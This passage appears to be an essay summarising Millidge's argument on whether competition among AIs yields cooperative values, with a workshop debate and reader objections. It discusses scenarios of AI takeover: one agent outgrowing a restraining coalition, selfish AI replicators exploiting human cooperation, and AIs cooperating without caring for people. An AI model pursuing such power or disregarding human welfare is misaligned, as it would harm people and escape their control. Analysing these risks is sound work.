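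That record is some evidence against the claim that competition destroys everything of value. It is weaker evidence about the future he predicts, because animals could never see that their pleasures left them with fewer descendants and redesign themselves to do without them.

### How competition can produce cooperation

Millidge accepts that competition will continue to shape values but is more hopeful about the result. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Both strategies in the hawk-dove game persist for a similar reason. An organism also can't spend the same energy on two abilities, so none can be best at everything.

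Millidge traces human kindness to competition too. A group that works together can defeat individuals who don't, so selection favoured friendship and affection, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as honour, duty and justice, and taught them to each generation. If AIs face similar problems, they might develop similar values.

This reverses Bostrom's worry, because here an agent's other goals help make it competitive. But the argument depends on conditions that AIs may not meet. Millidge lists roughly equal power, gains from working together, the ability to communicate and to remember who cheated, and limited computing power.

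Equal power matters because coalitions must be able to restrain their strongest member. Millidge points out that an agent needs far less power to exceed any other agent than to exceed all the others combined. Suppose one agent has 10 units of power and twenty others have 1 each, so that together they can stop it. If it grows by 10% per period and they grow by 5%, it will match their combined power after about 15 periods, so they must act before then.

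The number of competitors can matter as well as their strength. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* reports that speakers disagreed about whether states that look after their citizens can survive. Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own people badly. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which two competing states can reach an equilibrium that preserves their citizens' welfare. The model shows that the bad outcome isn't inevitable, but a world with two states is a special case.

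Limited computing power may be the most doubtful of Millidge's conditions. He regards moral rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually brings retaliation, and people can't reliably calculate the exceptions, so they do better never to steal. An AI that could work out each case would not need such a rule. It would cooperate whenever doing so served its goals, and might continue indefinitely without valuing its partners at all.

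Readers of the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, pressed this point. One asked whether an AI would need a recognisable version of each drive that Millidge lists, such as friendship, play and curiosity, to succeed in the environments it is likely to meet soon, and answered "pretty much no for each". This reader also thought that fast, selfish replicators could exploit people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them, and expected the interesting cooperation among AIs to begin only after people were gone.

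Selfish replicators might be stopped before they exploit people. Millidge expects well-disposed AIs to band together against the occasional paperclip maximiser, and recommends making as many AIs as possible well disposed from the start. The coalition would protect people if its members cared about them or if people still had something to offer, but cooperation among the members doesn't imply either.
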